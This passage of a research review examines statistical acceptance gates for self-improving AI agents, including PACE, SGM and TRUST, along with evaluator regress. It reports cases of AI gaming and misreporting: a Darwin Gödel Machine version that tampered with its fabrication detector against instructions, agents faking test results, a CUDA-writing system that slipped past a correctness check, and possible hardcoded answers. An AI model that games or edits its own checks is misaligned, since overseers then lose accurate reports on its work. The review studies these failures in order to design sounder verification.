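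*AgentX* reports that its judge makes mistakes. In one coding example, the judge misdiagnosed a failure and proposed an edit that conflicted with an existing rule, and the score fell from 3.67 to 1.80. The gate rejected the edit. *AgentX* concludes that the loop's reliability depends on this gate and not on a perfect judge. The gate catches bad edits when the judge still scores the results correctly. But if the judge wrongly favours longer proposals, it will ask for them and then score them higher, and the gate will accept the edit.

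The loop for the developing agent has a better reference point: past code changes that engineers approved. It turns these changes into tasks, hides the approved code from the agent, and has the judge compare the agent's code with it. A model still decides whether the two are equivalent, but the standard comes from outside the loop. On one complex module, the score rose from 2.60 to 4.90 after lessons from earlier failures were added to the instructions. This shows that the agent could fix problems it had already met, but is weaker evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar code.

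Models also tend to favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and people, even when human judges considered the summaries equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger its preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) adds that some of this preference is justified, because stronger models often give better answers. The preference is harmful when a model favours its own answer even though that answer is wrong. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

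This bias probably matters less in AgentX's loop than it would in a test that compares an agent's current model with a different one and uses one of the two as the judge. In AgentX's loop, the same model writes the output under both the old and new instructions, so a general bias toward its own style should raise both scores.

### High scores without the intended result

Sometimes a high score reflects a weakness in the evaluator. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of self-modifying coding agents, produced an example. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that agents sometimes claimed to have run software tests when they had not, and even wrote text that looked like test results. The team asked the system to reduce these fabrications and scored each new version with an automatic detector.

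Some versions addressed the problem, but another scored very well by interfering with the information the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change it. The fabrications continued, but the detector no longer registered them. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the code, which the archive preserves for every version. A gate based only on the score would have accepted this version.

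The AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025, had a similar failure in its main results. The system wrote programs for graphics processors, and an evaluator measured their speed and checked whether their output was correct. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code. Outside users who ran the published programs found that some were wrong, and one measured a slowdown where Sakana had reported a large gain. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluator that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company strengthened the evaluator and revised its claims.

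An agent can also get a high score by fitting the test too closely, even when the evaluator's code has no fault. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each had three runs to lower an error score on data from Quran recitations, with at most 30 experiments or an hour per run. Codex's average error was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code, and each of its runs beat all of Claude Code's. But Codex's final programs contained 19 to 41 six-digit numbers that could be part of stored answers, while Claude Code's contained none. Some of these numbers could be legitimate constants, and three runs per agent is a small sample. A greedy gate would still choose Codex's programs every time, although they may be less likely to work on new recitations.

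### Error, instructions or deception?

Calling all of these failures "cheating" obscures their different causes. An agent makes an error when it uses an invalid method without aiming to mislead, as when an AI scientist system lets test scores influence which project it reports. Luo and colleagues traced that bias to how the systems select projects, so it can occur without the model intending to mislead. The undisclosed datasets also look like an error, because the only explanation in the logs concerned speed, and leaving the change out of the paper could be an oversight.

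Claude Code's reversed verdicts are the clearest case of bias from instructions. The prompt told it to select results that matched the hypothesis, and it did. Alizadeh and colleagues do not interpret this as intentional manipulation. Instructions also partly explain the high rates of significant findings in simulated data, although those instructions were milder and called for a finding that was defensible as well as compelling.

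An agent deliberately deceives only if it internally represents a claim as false, or at least as unsupported, and makes the claim in order to mislead someone. None of these experiments establishes that an agent did this. Luna's record in the immigration study comes close to a misleading account, because the agent described its search as a "breadth check" and then chose the outcome with the clearest result. But a model's description of its own reasons can be wrong without being a lie.

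The Darwin Gödel Machine's interference with the detector is harder to excuse because it broke an explicit instruction. Even so, a search that generates many versions and rewards high scores will tend to find a way to interfere if one exists, whether or not any agent plans to deceive. The result is therefore good evidence that optimisation can defeat an evaluator, but only weak evidence about intent.

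A false acceptance does the same damage whether it is accidental or deliberate, but the cause affects which remedies work. Running an analysis fixed in advance on new users exposes an honest error, and a neutral prompt with a fixed decision rule removes much of the bias that instructions introduce. An agent deliberately deceiving its developers could behave well whenever it expected a check, so a clean record on checks it knew about would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

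## Can a stricter acceptance rule make self-certification valid?

A fixed decision rule stops an agent from lowering its standard of proof after it sees the data, but the standard may be too low from the start, as with a greedy gate. Three gates proposed for self-improving agents are stricter. PACE limits the chance of accepting each useless candidate. The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) limits the chance of accepting even one useless candidate in a whole run. TRUST limits the share of accepted updates that lose more than a set margin.

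### What a greedy gate adopts

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the greedy gate on small language models that solve school maths problems. The agent changed only its system prompt, the instructions placed before every question, and not the models' weights. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit, and the gate compared the old and new prompts on the same 40 questions. An audit then checked each adopted edit on 120 questions the gate never saw. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit questions did not rise.

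In one experiment, no large gain was available, and the models answered with some randomness, so the same prompt could score differently each time. The greedy gate adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The largest lost none even though all its edits were false, so those edits probably did little except lengthen the prompt. PACE adopted about one edit per three runs on the two smaller models and none on the largest. Each model had only three runs. An audit of 120 questions also misses very small gains, so the true share of useless edits may be somewhat lower.

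A gate that accepts nothing would also have done well in that experiment. ZayxShawn therefore ran another, in which the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. In five runs on each of two models, PACE adopted that repair and nothing else. The greedy gate adopted three or more edits per run, and 30 to 42% of them were false. On the mid-sized model, both gates gained 57 points. On the larger one, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy gate 54, but the greedy gate's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

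Gao and colleagues describe in detail one case in which a greedy gate accepted a change that made an agent worse. The agent, which wrote programs, proposed to stop work once its program seemed to pass the first example in the task description. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average score rose by four points, so the gate accepted the change. If the two versions were equally good, at least four of the six changed scores would favour the new version 34% of the time. On 300 held-out problems, the change lowered the average score from 75.1% to 67.0%.

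### PACE: a limit for each candidate

PACE uses the betting test described earlier. It bets half the current wealth each time and accepts a candidate if the wealth reaches 20, so each useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. If the questions run out first, PACE keeps the incumbent. In the experiment with the planted fault, stopping tests early reduced the number of evaluations by about 18%.

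The limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 30 useless candidates, PACE may accept up to 1.5 of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance can reach 79%. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds but left it out because it sometimes rejected the one real improvement.

A small question set makes PACE much stricter than the 5% limit suggests. With these bets, wealth can reach 20 only if the candidate is at some point at least eight questions ahead of the incumbent, which is 20 points on a set of 40 questions. PACE could easily detect a repair worth 57 points, but it would nearly always reject a real gain of five. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. The greedy gate gained all 18, although 17% of its acceptances were harmful.

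### SGM: a limit for the whole run

SGM, the gate that Wu and colleagues propose, gives the entire run one error budget, δ. Each attempt to certify a candidate spends part of the budget, for example

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

on attempt k. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets a significance level of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The levels never add up to more than δ, however long the run, because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1). In the sum, each −1/(k + 1) cancels the next term's +1/(k + 1), which leaves only the initial 1.

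The guarantee needs one condition. Let Hₖ be the event that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and Aₖ the event that the gate accepts it. If candidate k is no better, the test must accept it with probability at most αₖ, given everything that happened before the test. It follows that P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, which statisticians call the union bound. Therefore

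P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ Σ P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ Σ αₖ ≤ δ.

The attempts need not be independent. The proposer may study every earlier result before choosing the next candidate, as long as the new test is valid for that candidate. Failed and interrupted attempts also use up budget, since otherwise an agent could restart an unlucky test without penalty. If the performance measure stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no accepted update ever makes the system worse.

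Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a small problem where they could calculate every candidate's true gain. The system estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into slices, and each candidate changed the number of slices. The score was the share of areas estimated to within 0.001. A greedy gate compared the versions on eight randomly drawn curves. SGM used the same comparison to choose candidates, then tested them on up to 1,024 further draws.

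Across 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, the greedy gate made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of its runs, while SGM made none. The average final score was 77.7% with SGM and 75.8% with the greedy gate, but SGM used 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that tested every candidate at the 0.05 level, with no error budget for the whole run, also made no false acceptances and used slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. When the required precision was ten times stricter, even the greedy gate made no false acceptances, so SGM's extra evaluations brought no benefit.

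In four simulated settings with a mix of good, useless and harmful candidates, the shared budget reduced errors. With SGM, 0.15 to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.4 to 4.0% with the simpler gate. But SGM also accepted fewer real improvements and had a lower final score in all four settings. Its total improvement was about 4% smaller than the simpler gate's where the largest available gains were big, and about three-quarters smaller where they were small.

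Almost all the errors that SGM avoided were acceptances of updates with no effect. The simpler gate accepted a harmful update in at most one of 2,000 runs per setting. A company that loses nothing by adopting a neutral update would therefore have done better with the simpler gate. The stricter gate makes more sense if each neutral update adds code that later updates must work around.

The image-classifier run described earlier is SGM's only certified example from actual training, and it does not test the shared budget. The first candidate's p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, so it would have passed at any practical significance level. The second candidate classified slightly fewer of the new draws correctly than the incumbent did, so even a greedy gate would have rejected it on those draws.

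Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier learning results as exploratory. In one earlier run of 40 proposals, the system adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. When the researchers rechecked the second adoption under plausible assumptions about the test, the lower limit for the gain was well below zero. In another experiment, they had reported a gain of 5.5 points, but a matched comparison gave 1.5. The changes may still have helped, but the published evidence is not enough to certify them.

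### How much evidence does a small gain need?

For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tasks that is enough for a test of fixed size. If g is the true gain and b is the acceptable chance of missing it,

n > (2 / g²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/b))².

Suppose a candidate raises the success rate by two percentage points (g = 0.02) and the test must have 80% power (b = 0.2). With δ = 0.05, the first attempt needs 5,000 × (1.921 + 1.269)², or about 51,000 pairs.

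| Attempt | Significance level | Pairs by the formula | Pairs if the versions disagree on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 51,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 82,000 | 4,300 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 113,000 | 6,900 |

The formula is conservative because it must hold even when the two versions' scores differ widely on every task. The last column uses the usual approximation for paired successes and failures. If both versions get the same result on 90% of tasks, there is much less noise and the test needs far fewer pairs. This helps self-improving agents because most edits change only a few results.

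The amount of data needed grows slowly with each attempt. The hundredth attempt has a significance level 5,000 times stricter than the first but needs only two to four times as many pairs. The size of the gain matters far more, because detecting a gain half as large takes four times as much data.

Many agents are tested on fewer tasks than even the smaller figures require. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its most promising agents on 200 tasks. If two versions of an agent get different results on 20% of tasks, a 200-task test has 80% power at SGM's first significance level only when the true gain is at least about nine percentage points.

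### Does the budget eventually stop all progress?

An agent that never gives later attempts more data will eventually stop improving under SGM. Wu and colleagues prove this using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a set of results is under the candidate's true performance than under no improvement. Suppose the ratio can never exceed some number C. A useless candidate passes attempt k with probability at most αₖ, so even an excellent one passes with probability at most C × αₖ. The expected number of acceptances over an endless run is then at most

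C × Σ αₖ ≤ C × δ,

which is finite.

For example, if each attempt uses at most ten win-or-loss results, C is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With δ = 0.05, the agent can expect at most about 51 acceptances, however many good ideas it has. With 512 results per attempt, the limit is about 10¹⁵³, which is too high to matter in practice.

The proof also requires new evidence for each attempt, significance levels with a finite sum, and a test that would limit errors even if the current candidate were useless. An agent can avoid the conclusion by gradually using more data, which, as the table shows, can keep its power to detect a two-point gain at 80%. Resetting the budget would also allow more acceptances, but the original guarantee would no longer cover the whole run.

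### TRUST: a limit on the share of bad updates

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, allows more mistakes if the agent also makes more successful updates. Let R be the number of accepted updates in a run and F the number that lowered true performance by at least a margin ε. The false evolution rate is

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where E is the average over possible runs. TRUST keeps this rate at or below a chosen budget q.

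Before each test, the gate divides the candidate's significance level by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, and deducts the result from the budget. In the main experiments, q was 0.30 and runs lasted 30 rounds, so the default deduction was 0.01 per round. The first candidate was therefore tested at a level of 0.01 and had to reach a betting wealth of 100. After four acceptances, the same deduction allowed a level of 0.05, which required a wealth of 20.

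Each deduction equals the most that a test can add to the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. Suppose the agent has already accepted r updates. If the next update it accepts is bad, that update adds at most 1/(r + 1) to the final share, because the run will end with at least r + 1 acceptances. The chance of this mistake is at most the significance level α, so the test adds at most α/(r + 1) to the expected share, which is the amount deducted. The deductions never total more than q, so the expected share is at most q.

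Before each test, a language model may adjust how much of the budget the test uses, giving more to promising candidates. Bad judgment by the model cannot break the guarantee, because the gate sets the level before the results are available and never exceeds the budget. On one benchmark, the final score was 44.9% with the model's advice and 43.8% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

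Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks with two language models. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, DROP tests reasoning about written passages, and APPS contains programming problems. They ran each gate five times per setting, using up to 40 validation tasks per round from a pool of 200. They measured gains on 300 separate test tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Greedy | PACE | SGM | TRUST |
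|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 26.5 |
| Average gain, in points | 23.6 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 24.8 |

On average, 45.59% of the greedy gate's accepted updates brought no improvement on the test tasks, compared with 2.78% for TRUST and 1.1% for PACE. The variation between runs implies that only two of TRUST's 30 runs contained such an update.

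Yet the greedy gate's final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, and it was the highest in two of the six settings. The greedy gate accepted so many more of the good candidates that they nearly made up for the bad ones. These results give an operator who cares only about the final score little reason to choose TRUST. The case for TRUST is stronger if users depend on the agent during the run, because the greedy agent's largest fall from an earlier score averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

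Every gate was tested on an agent that started with deliberate faults. On HotpotQA, for example, the agent was instructed to answer every question with the title of the first article shown. This is a fair test of whether a gate can recognise large repairs, but it is weaker evidence of how well a gate would work on an agent that is already well tuned, whose remaining gains may be a point or two.

SGM's poor results come largely from the small samples. With 40 tasks, the version in the table needed a measured gain of more than 32 points to accept the first candidate, and more than 52 points by the thirtieth attempt. No gate with a strict guarantee can certify small gains from so little data. TRUST accepted more updates partly because it tested a claim that was easier to establish.

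### Tolerated losses and bio-creep

PACE and SGM test whether a candidate is better than the incumbent. TRUST uses a noninferiority test, which checks whether the candidate is worse by less than a margin ε. In the main experiments ε was 0.10, so an update that lowered the score by nine points did not count as an error. The guarantee allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose ten points or more, and it puts no limit on how many lose less. The measured rate of 2.78% is much lower, but no theorem guarantees it.

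On HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model, TRUST accepted no updates with the margin ε set to zero. It gained 4.9 points with a margin of five points and 11.6 with a margin of ten. Raising the margin to 15 left the gain at 11.6, but 58% of accepted updates then brought no improvement, and the largest fall averaged 5.3 points.

A wide margin admits so many useless updates because TRUST's betting rule treats each task on which the versions tie as evidence that the candidate is not much worse, and increases the wealth. With a 15-point margin, a candidate that ties on all 40 tasks ends with a wealth of about 45, or 23 with the largest correction for reused data. With the default charges, the threshold falls to 20 after four acceptances, and from then on an update that changes nothing can pass.

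Small tolerated losses can add up. An agent that starts at 80% and accepts five updates that each lose nine points ends at 35%, yet none of those updates counts as an error under TRUST's definition. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same danger in medical software that its maker keeps updating.

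They simulated a diagnostic program with two measures, the share of ill patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates the program was 1.25 points worse on both measures. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version kept approving them, and both measures ended far below where they had started.

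Feng and colleagues prevent this by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The second update in the simulation then fails because it is worse than the original on both measures. Comparing updates only with the original is not enough. In another simulation, where the program improved greatly and then alternated between decline and recovery, this rule approved nearly every update, since even the declining versions were better than the original.

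Their policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals, but only within a moving window, which covered 15 time points in the simulations. Old tests stop counting against the budget when they leave the window, so the policy can keep approving updates indefinitely but sets no fixed limit on errors over the program's whole life.

Noninferiority tests are still useful when an update has another benefit. The YouTube change that made training four times faster would have failed a test that required a gain on the site-wide metric. But ten such changes, each with a possible loss of 0.05%, could together lose 0.5%, and no single test would detect the total. A self-improving agent can guard against this by keeping its earlier accepted versions and testing each candidate against them, though this requires more evaluations every round.

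### What happens when the agent reuses its test tasks?

All three guarantees require that a useless candidate have no unfair advantage on the test tasks, but a proposer that has studied those tasks can give it one. Suppose PACE uses the same 40 questions every round, the incumbent got eight of them wrong, and the proposer writes the answers to those eight into the candidate's prompt. If nothing else changes, the candidate wins all eight and PACE accepts it, although it is no better on new questions.

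According to ZayxShawn, the theorem covers each candidate's own test, and reuse across the loop is an empirical matter. The experiments are reassuring for a proposer that makes general edits to a prompt, but they do not show what would happen with one that can store answers.

In a harsher test, Gao and colleagues let an agent store answers, applied a greedy gate, and used the same 20 HotpotQA questions to propose and validate updates. The average validation score rose by 24.4 points. The score on new questions was 5.1 points above its starting level after one round but 2.2 points below it after ten.

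In one case, the agent had failed a question about a Lady Gaga remix album, so it saved the question and its answer as a memory. The memory corrected the answer when the question came up again, and the greedy gate accepted the update. But the word "album" also triggered the memory during an unrelated question about a South Korean band, and the memory pushed an article the agent needed out of its context. On the full test set, the update made 13 answers worse and none better.

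TRUST tries to correct for reuse. Its parameter β specifies how much better reuse may make an unacceptable candidate look, and the gate requires more evidence when it is more likely to draw a used task. The main setting, β = 0.01, allows for an advantage of two percentage points on used tasks.

The guarantee holds only if this allowance is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no way to estimate it from data. Suppose the agent has used 40 tasks and a candidate stores the answers to three that the incumbent failed. Its score on those tasks could rise by 7.5 points, well above the allowance. A larger β is safer but rejects more good updates. On HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model, raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the final gain from 11.6 points to 2.8.

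SGM's image experiment draws a new random sample from a fixed pool for each attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that this test remains valid even if the proposer knows earlier results from the pool, as long as the candidate is final before the sample is drawn. But the certificate covers only accuracy on that pool. A model that has memorised the pool scores higher on it, so the gate can correctly certify a gain that would not appear on new images.

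Sun and colleagues propose a stricter method, REUSE, which combines the accept-or-reject feedback described earlier with an error budget that covers every possible sequence of decisions. Before the tenth attempt there are at most 2⁹ = 512 such sequences. In a simple version that divides SGM's tenth significance level evenly among them, the sample-size formula gives about 125,000 tasks instead of 82,000. The same 125,000 tasks can serve all ten attempts, whereas using new tasks for each attempt would require about 709,000 in total. The saving disappears if the proposer can read the task logs.

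### Wider frameworks

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds SGM's gate into a larger design called SEA. The agent may change its harness and a small component that chooses among short strategy instructions, but not the underlying language model. Each proposed change must pass the gate, which records the decision and how much of the error budget was used.

The agent's updates also change the data and tests it will meet later, but most of the theorems that SEA relies on assume that the agent has no influence on either. Sengupta conjectures that the guarantees still hold despite this feedback, but does not prove it. They could hold even where the existing proofs no longer apply.

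SEA solved four or five more of 52 software tasks than a control version, depending on the language model, but each comparison was a single run. Those runs left out the SGM-based gate because it took too long, so they are not evidence that the gate works.

Cai and colleagues analyze safe changes to an agent's harness. They propose a validation rule with theoretical guarantees and find that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine the performance ceiling of reliable self-improvement. The sample-size formula helps explain why. At SGM's tenth attempt, certifying a two-point gain takes about 82,000 pairs, and a one-point gain takes about 327,000. An agent that has already made its large improvements may keep finding small ones that are real but not worth the evaluation needed to certify them.

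## What if an update changes the test or the goal?

The guarantees of PACE, SGM and TRUST all concern a fixed score. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the program that calculates the score, and the guarantees do not cover that edit.

Suppose staff grade a sample of the support agent's work, and a certified update raises the share of resolved requests from 60% to 65%. The agent then switches to a new evaluator, which counts a request as resolved if the customer does not write back within two days. The next certified update raises the score on this measure from 70% to 80%. The same update might lower the staff-graded share from 65% to 50%, because curt replies make customers give up. Both certificates are correct, but they don't justify the switch because neither compares the two evaluators.

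### Proof before change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that may rewrite even its own standards. It starts with code for acting in the world, a search program for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after it proves that

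utility of making this change now > utility of continuing to search.

The right-hand side includes every better change the search might find later, so if the axioms are consistent, making a proved change is better than waiting for any alternative. The proof must also cover the change's effect on all later self-modifications. If a rewrite would damage the proof searcher and so reduce future reward, the machine cannot prove it useful.

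The machine may also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. If the old function counts resolved requests, the machine cannot switch to customer satisfaction merely because satisfaction matters more. The designer's first utility function governs every later change, even if none of the original code survives, so a bad choice has lasting effects. Schmidhuber notes that the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, in an environment where repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward.

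Wu and colleagues replace the proof with an experiment because proofs about complex learning systems are hard to obtain. Better theorem provers would only partly solve this, since the proof also needs axioms that describe how users and tasks behave. An experiment doesn't need such axioms, but it establishes less. Its result may be wrong, and it compares the candidate only with the current version, not with whatever the agent might find by waiting. It also measures how well each version does the test tasks, not how the change will affect later updates.

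### What the agent must not edit

SGM therefore lets an agent change itself only outside a protected verification layer. The layer has four parts, and an agent that could edit any of them could get worthless updates accepted.

- **The scoring rule.** The agent could raise its score without doing the tasks any better.
- **Access to the confirmation data**, the tasks reserved for the final test. The agent could read them and store the answers.
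- **The acceptance code.** The agent could lower the threshold, or install a different version from the one that passed.
- **The error-budget record.** The agent could delete its failed attempts.

The budget record is the easiest to overlook. If the agent reset the count after every failure, each candidate would be tested at the lenient level meant for the first attempt, such as 0.025. In independent tests of 100 useless candidates, the chance of accepting at least one could reach 92%. SGM prevents this by recording each attempt's share of the budget before revealing any results.

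Ordinary software can enforce much of this. In the image-classifier experiment, Wu and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the model files to confirm the second round started from the model the gate had accepted. They say any change to the verification layer needs a separate argument for its validity, and that a certificate issued under the old rule does not authorise it.

### Who judges a new evaluator?

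It is hard to supply that separate argument if the agent may revise everything:

1. The agent proposes to replace evaluator A with evaluator B.
2. To show that B is better, it needs a standard for judging evaluators.
3. B cannot be that standard, because an evaluator that gives everything full marks would approve itself.
4. If A is the standard, the agent can adopt B only when A favours the switch, so A's mistakes about the goal persist. The Gödel machine works this way.
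5. If the standard is something else, C, then C decides. If the agent may also revise C, it needs a standard for that revision, and the problem returns to step 2.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a similar regress for the program that proposes improvements. A second program can improve the first, but then a third is needed to improve the second, and so on. They avoid this by letting the improving program edit itself. This works because a separate test still measures the results, so it would not work for the test itself. Their experiments keep the evaluation procedure fixed.

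One reply is to keep a small core fixed and let the agent change the rest. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, in which agents that write research papers improve alongside agents that review them. In each stage of the search, one frozen reviewer grades all the writers, while rival reviewers take a test on papers that already have accept or reject decisions. A rival replaces the frozen reviewer at the end of the stage only if it has the best cautious score on that test. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from two reviewers are not comparable.

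A panel of AI reviewers later accepted 40.5% of the resulting papers, compared with 21.8% for a baseline whose reviewer never changed. This is good evidence that an agent can usefully replace its evaluator when the replacement is tested on a fixed set of labelled examples. It is weaker evidence that the papers are better, because AI systems also judged the final result. The fixed test also measures reviewers only on existing papers, while the chosen reviewer goes on to grade papers from writers that the search selected for scoring well with a reviewer.

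Iacob and colleagues address part of this gap by collecting papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarding its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and AI papers. But this method treats every such acceptance as a mistake, although some of the papers may have deserved to be accepted. The standard for choosing reviewers is also no longer fixed, because it depends on what earlier reviewers accepted.

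Another reply is to give the separate validity argument that Wu and colleagues require. This works well when the new evaluator is supposed to do the same job as the old one. If an agent rewrites the scoring code to run faster, a proof that both versions always give the same score is enough. If the new evaluator is supposed to be more accurate, the agent could show that it agrees with staff on 95% of 500 hand-graded requests, compared with 85% for the old one. But the staff's grades are then the standard, and the agent has not shown that the staff are grading the right thing.

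An outside judge also stops the regress for the agent, as long as the agent cannot influence the judge. The judge's standard may still be poor, and someone may later have good reason to change it. People face the same regress when they revise their own standards, and they usually stop at a standard they accept for reasons other than a further test.

All three replies therefore end the regress by leaving some standard outside the agent's control. *VeriEvolve* (2026) finds that recent systems that change their own evaluators do the same, checking each new one against an external benchmark, a formal verifier, known correct answers or human judgement. An agent can use such a standard to certify a new evaluator, but at least one standard it uses must remain uncertified.

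### YouTube's changing reward

YouTube's offline agent regularly changes the reward, a measure that sounds like the goal. The reward is the formula that turns a viewer's behaviour into the number the ranking network learns to predict. The agent finds ideas by searching viewing records for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. Its successful new formula multiplied the old one by a factor that reflects whether the viewer is actively engaging with the site.

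The prediction error cannot show whether a new reward is better. Suppose the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. If the agent halves every reward and the network halves its predictions, the error falls by 75%, but the network still ranks the videos in the same order. If the agent sets all the rewards to zero, the network can predict them perfectly but learns nothing useful.

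The system's substitute score, such as the correlation with long watches, avoids this problem because changing the formula does not change the recorded watch times. The score is still biased towards some goals, since a reward that promotes short but satisfying videos might score badly.

The company's main live metrics, their order of importance and the guardrails stay fixed. They are part of the agents' written instructions, and the agents have no tool for changing them. So people, not the agents, chose the standard for judging whether a new reward is an improvement. Engineers still review the results, and Wang and colleagues expect the engineers to focus on setting guardrails and long-term aims in future.

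The agent changed what the network learns to predict, but the live metrics still defined success. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate what happened when they write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success". If the agent could also remove a guardrail from its instructions, a live test on the remaining metrics could not show whether removing it was a good idea.

### How far may the agent change itself?

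Even with a fixed test, an agent can change itself so much that its data no longer supports what it learns. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that learns a rule for sorting examples into two classes and may enlarge the set of rules it can learn. They ask when the agent keeps a distribution-free guarantee, which means that a known number of examples is enough to find a rule close to the best available one, whatever distribution the examples come from.

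The guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all rules that the agent could reach by modifying itself has a finite capacity. The capacity of a set of rules, known as its VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

Their example is an agent that labels points on a line as plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once. It can label two points in all four possible ways but cannot label three points plus, minus, plus. Its capacity is therefore two, and in general a polynomial of degree d has capacity d + 1. If the labels of 20 training points are coin flips, an agent that keeps raising the degree can label all 20 correctly by degree 19, but it will still be right only half the time on new points. More data does not solve this, because the agent can raise the degree again.

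Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate with two conditions. The candidate must belong to a set of rules whose capacity the designer capped before looking at the validation data. Its measured error must also be lower than the incumbent's by at least

2e + m,

where m is the required true gain and e is a limit on the gap between measured and true error. With high probability, this limit holds for every rule in the set at once. In the worst case, the candidate's true error is e higher than measured and the incumbent's is e lower, which still leaves a true gain of m. The agent may reuse the same validation data as often as it likes, but it must not use the results to change the cap. The gate therefore needs the same protection as SGM's verification layer. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say openly that they do not fully solve the problem of guarding the guard.

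A real agent's capacity is easy to keep finite but rarely small enough to help. An agent that may write any prompt of up to 1,000 eight-bit characters has fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ prompts to choose from, so its capacity is finite. But a standard bound requires about 1.1 million test tasks to ensure, with 95% probability, that every prompt's measured success rate is within five percentage points of its true rate. An agent that tries a few hundred prompts needs far fewer tasks.

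An agent with unlimited capacity may still learn well. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often do well despite very high capacity. Their proof that an agent would push its capacity beyond any limit assumes that it values extra capacity for its own sake. The theorem also doesn't rule out certifying a particular candidate. If the candidate is final and the gate tests it on new tasks, the certificate is valid no matter how many alternatives the agent could have reached. The capacity limit matters mainly when an agent relies on its training score or reuses its test data.

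### When users or tasks change

Most of these guarantees assume that future tasks resemble the test tasks. Suppose the incumbent resolves 60% of account questions and 60% of refund requests, while the candidate resolves 65% of account questions but only 50% of refund requests. If 20% of requests concern refunds, the candidate resolves 62% overall, more than the incumbent. If refunds later make up half of all requests, it resolves 57.5%, less than the incumbent. The certificate was correct when the gate issued it, but it no longer supports using the candidate.

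*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) studies this problem in medical software. The earlier policies against bio-creep limit errors only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng's method, learning-to-approve, instead runs several approval rules side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The rules range from one that adopts nearly every update immediately to one that never uses the software's predictions and passes every case to a human expert, which incurs a fixed penalty.

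The option to pass cases on makes a guarantee possible. If conditions change by no more than a known amount between periods, the average loss stays below the loss assigned to passing a case on plus a chosen margin. This guarantee is fairly loose. It limits the average loss over the whole time span, not the loss from each update, and in Feng's simulations the margin was 60% of the loss assigned to passing a case on. The method also needs correct answers for a representative sample of recent cases.

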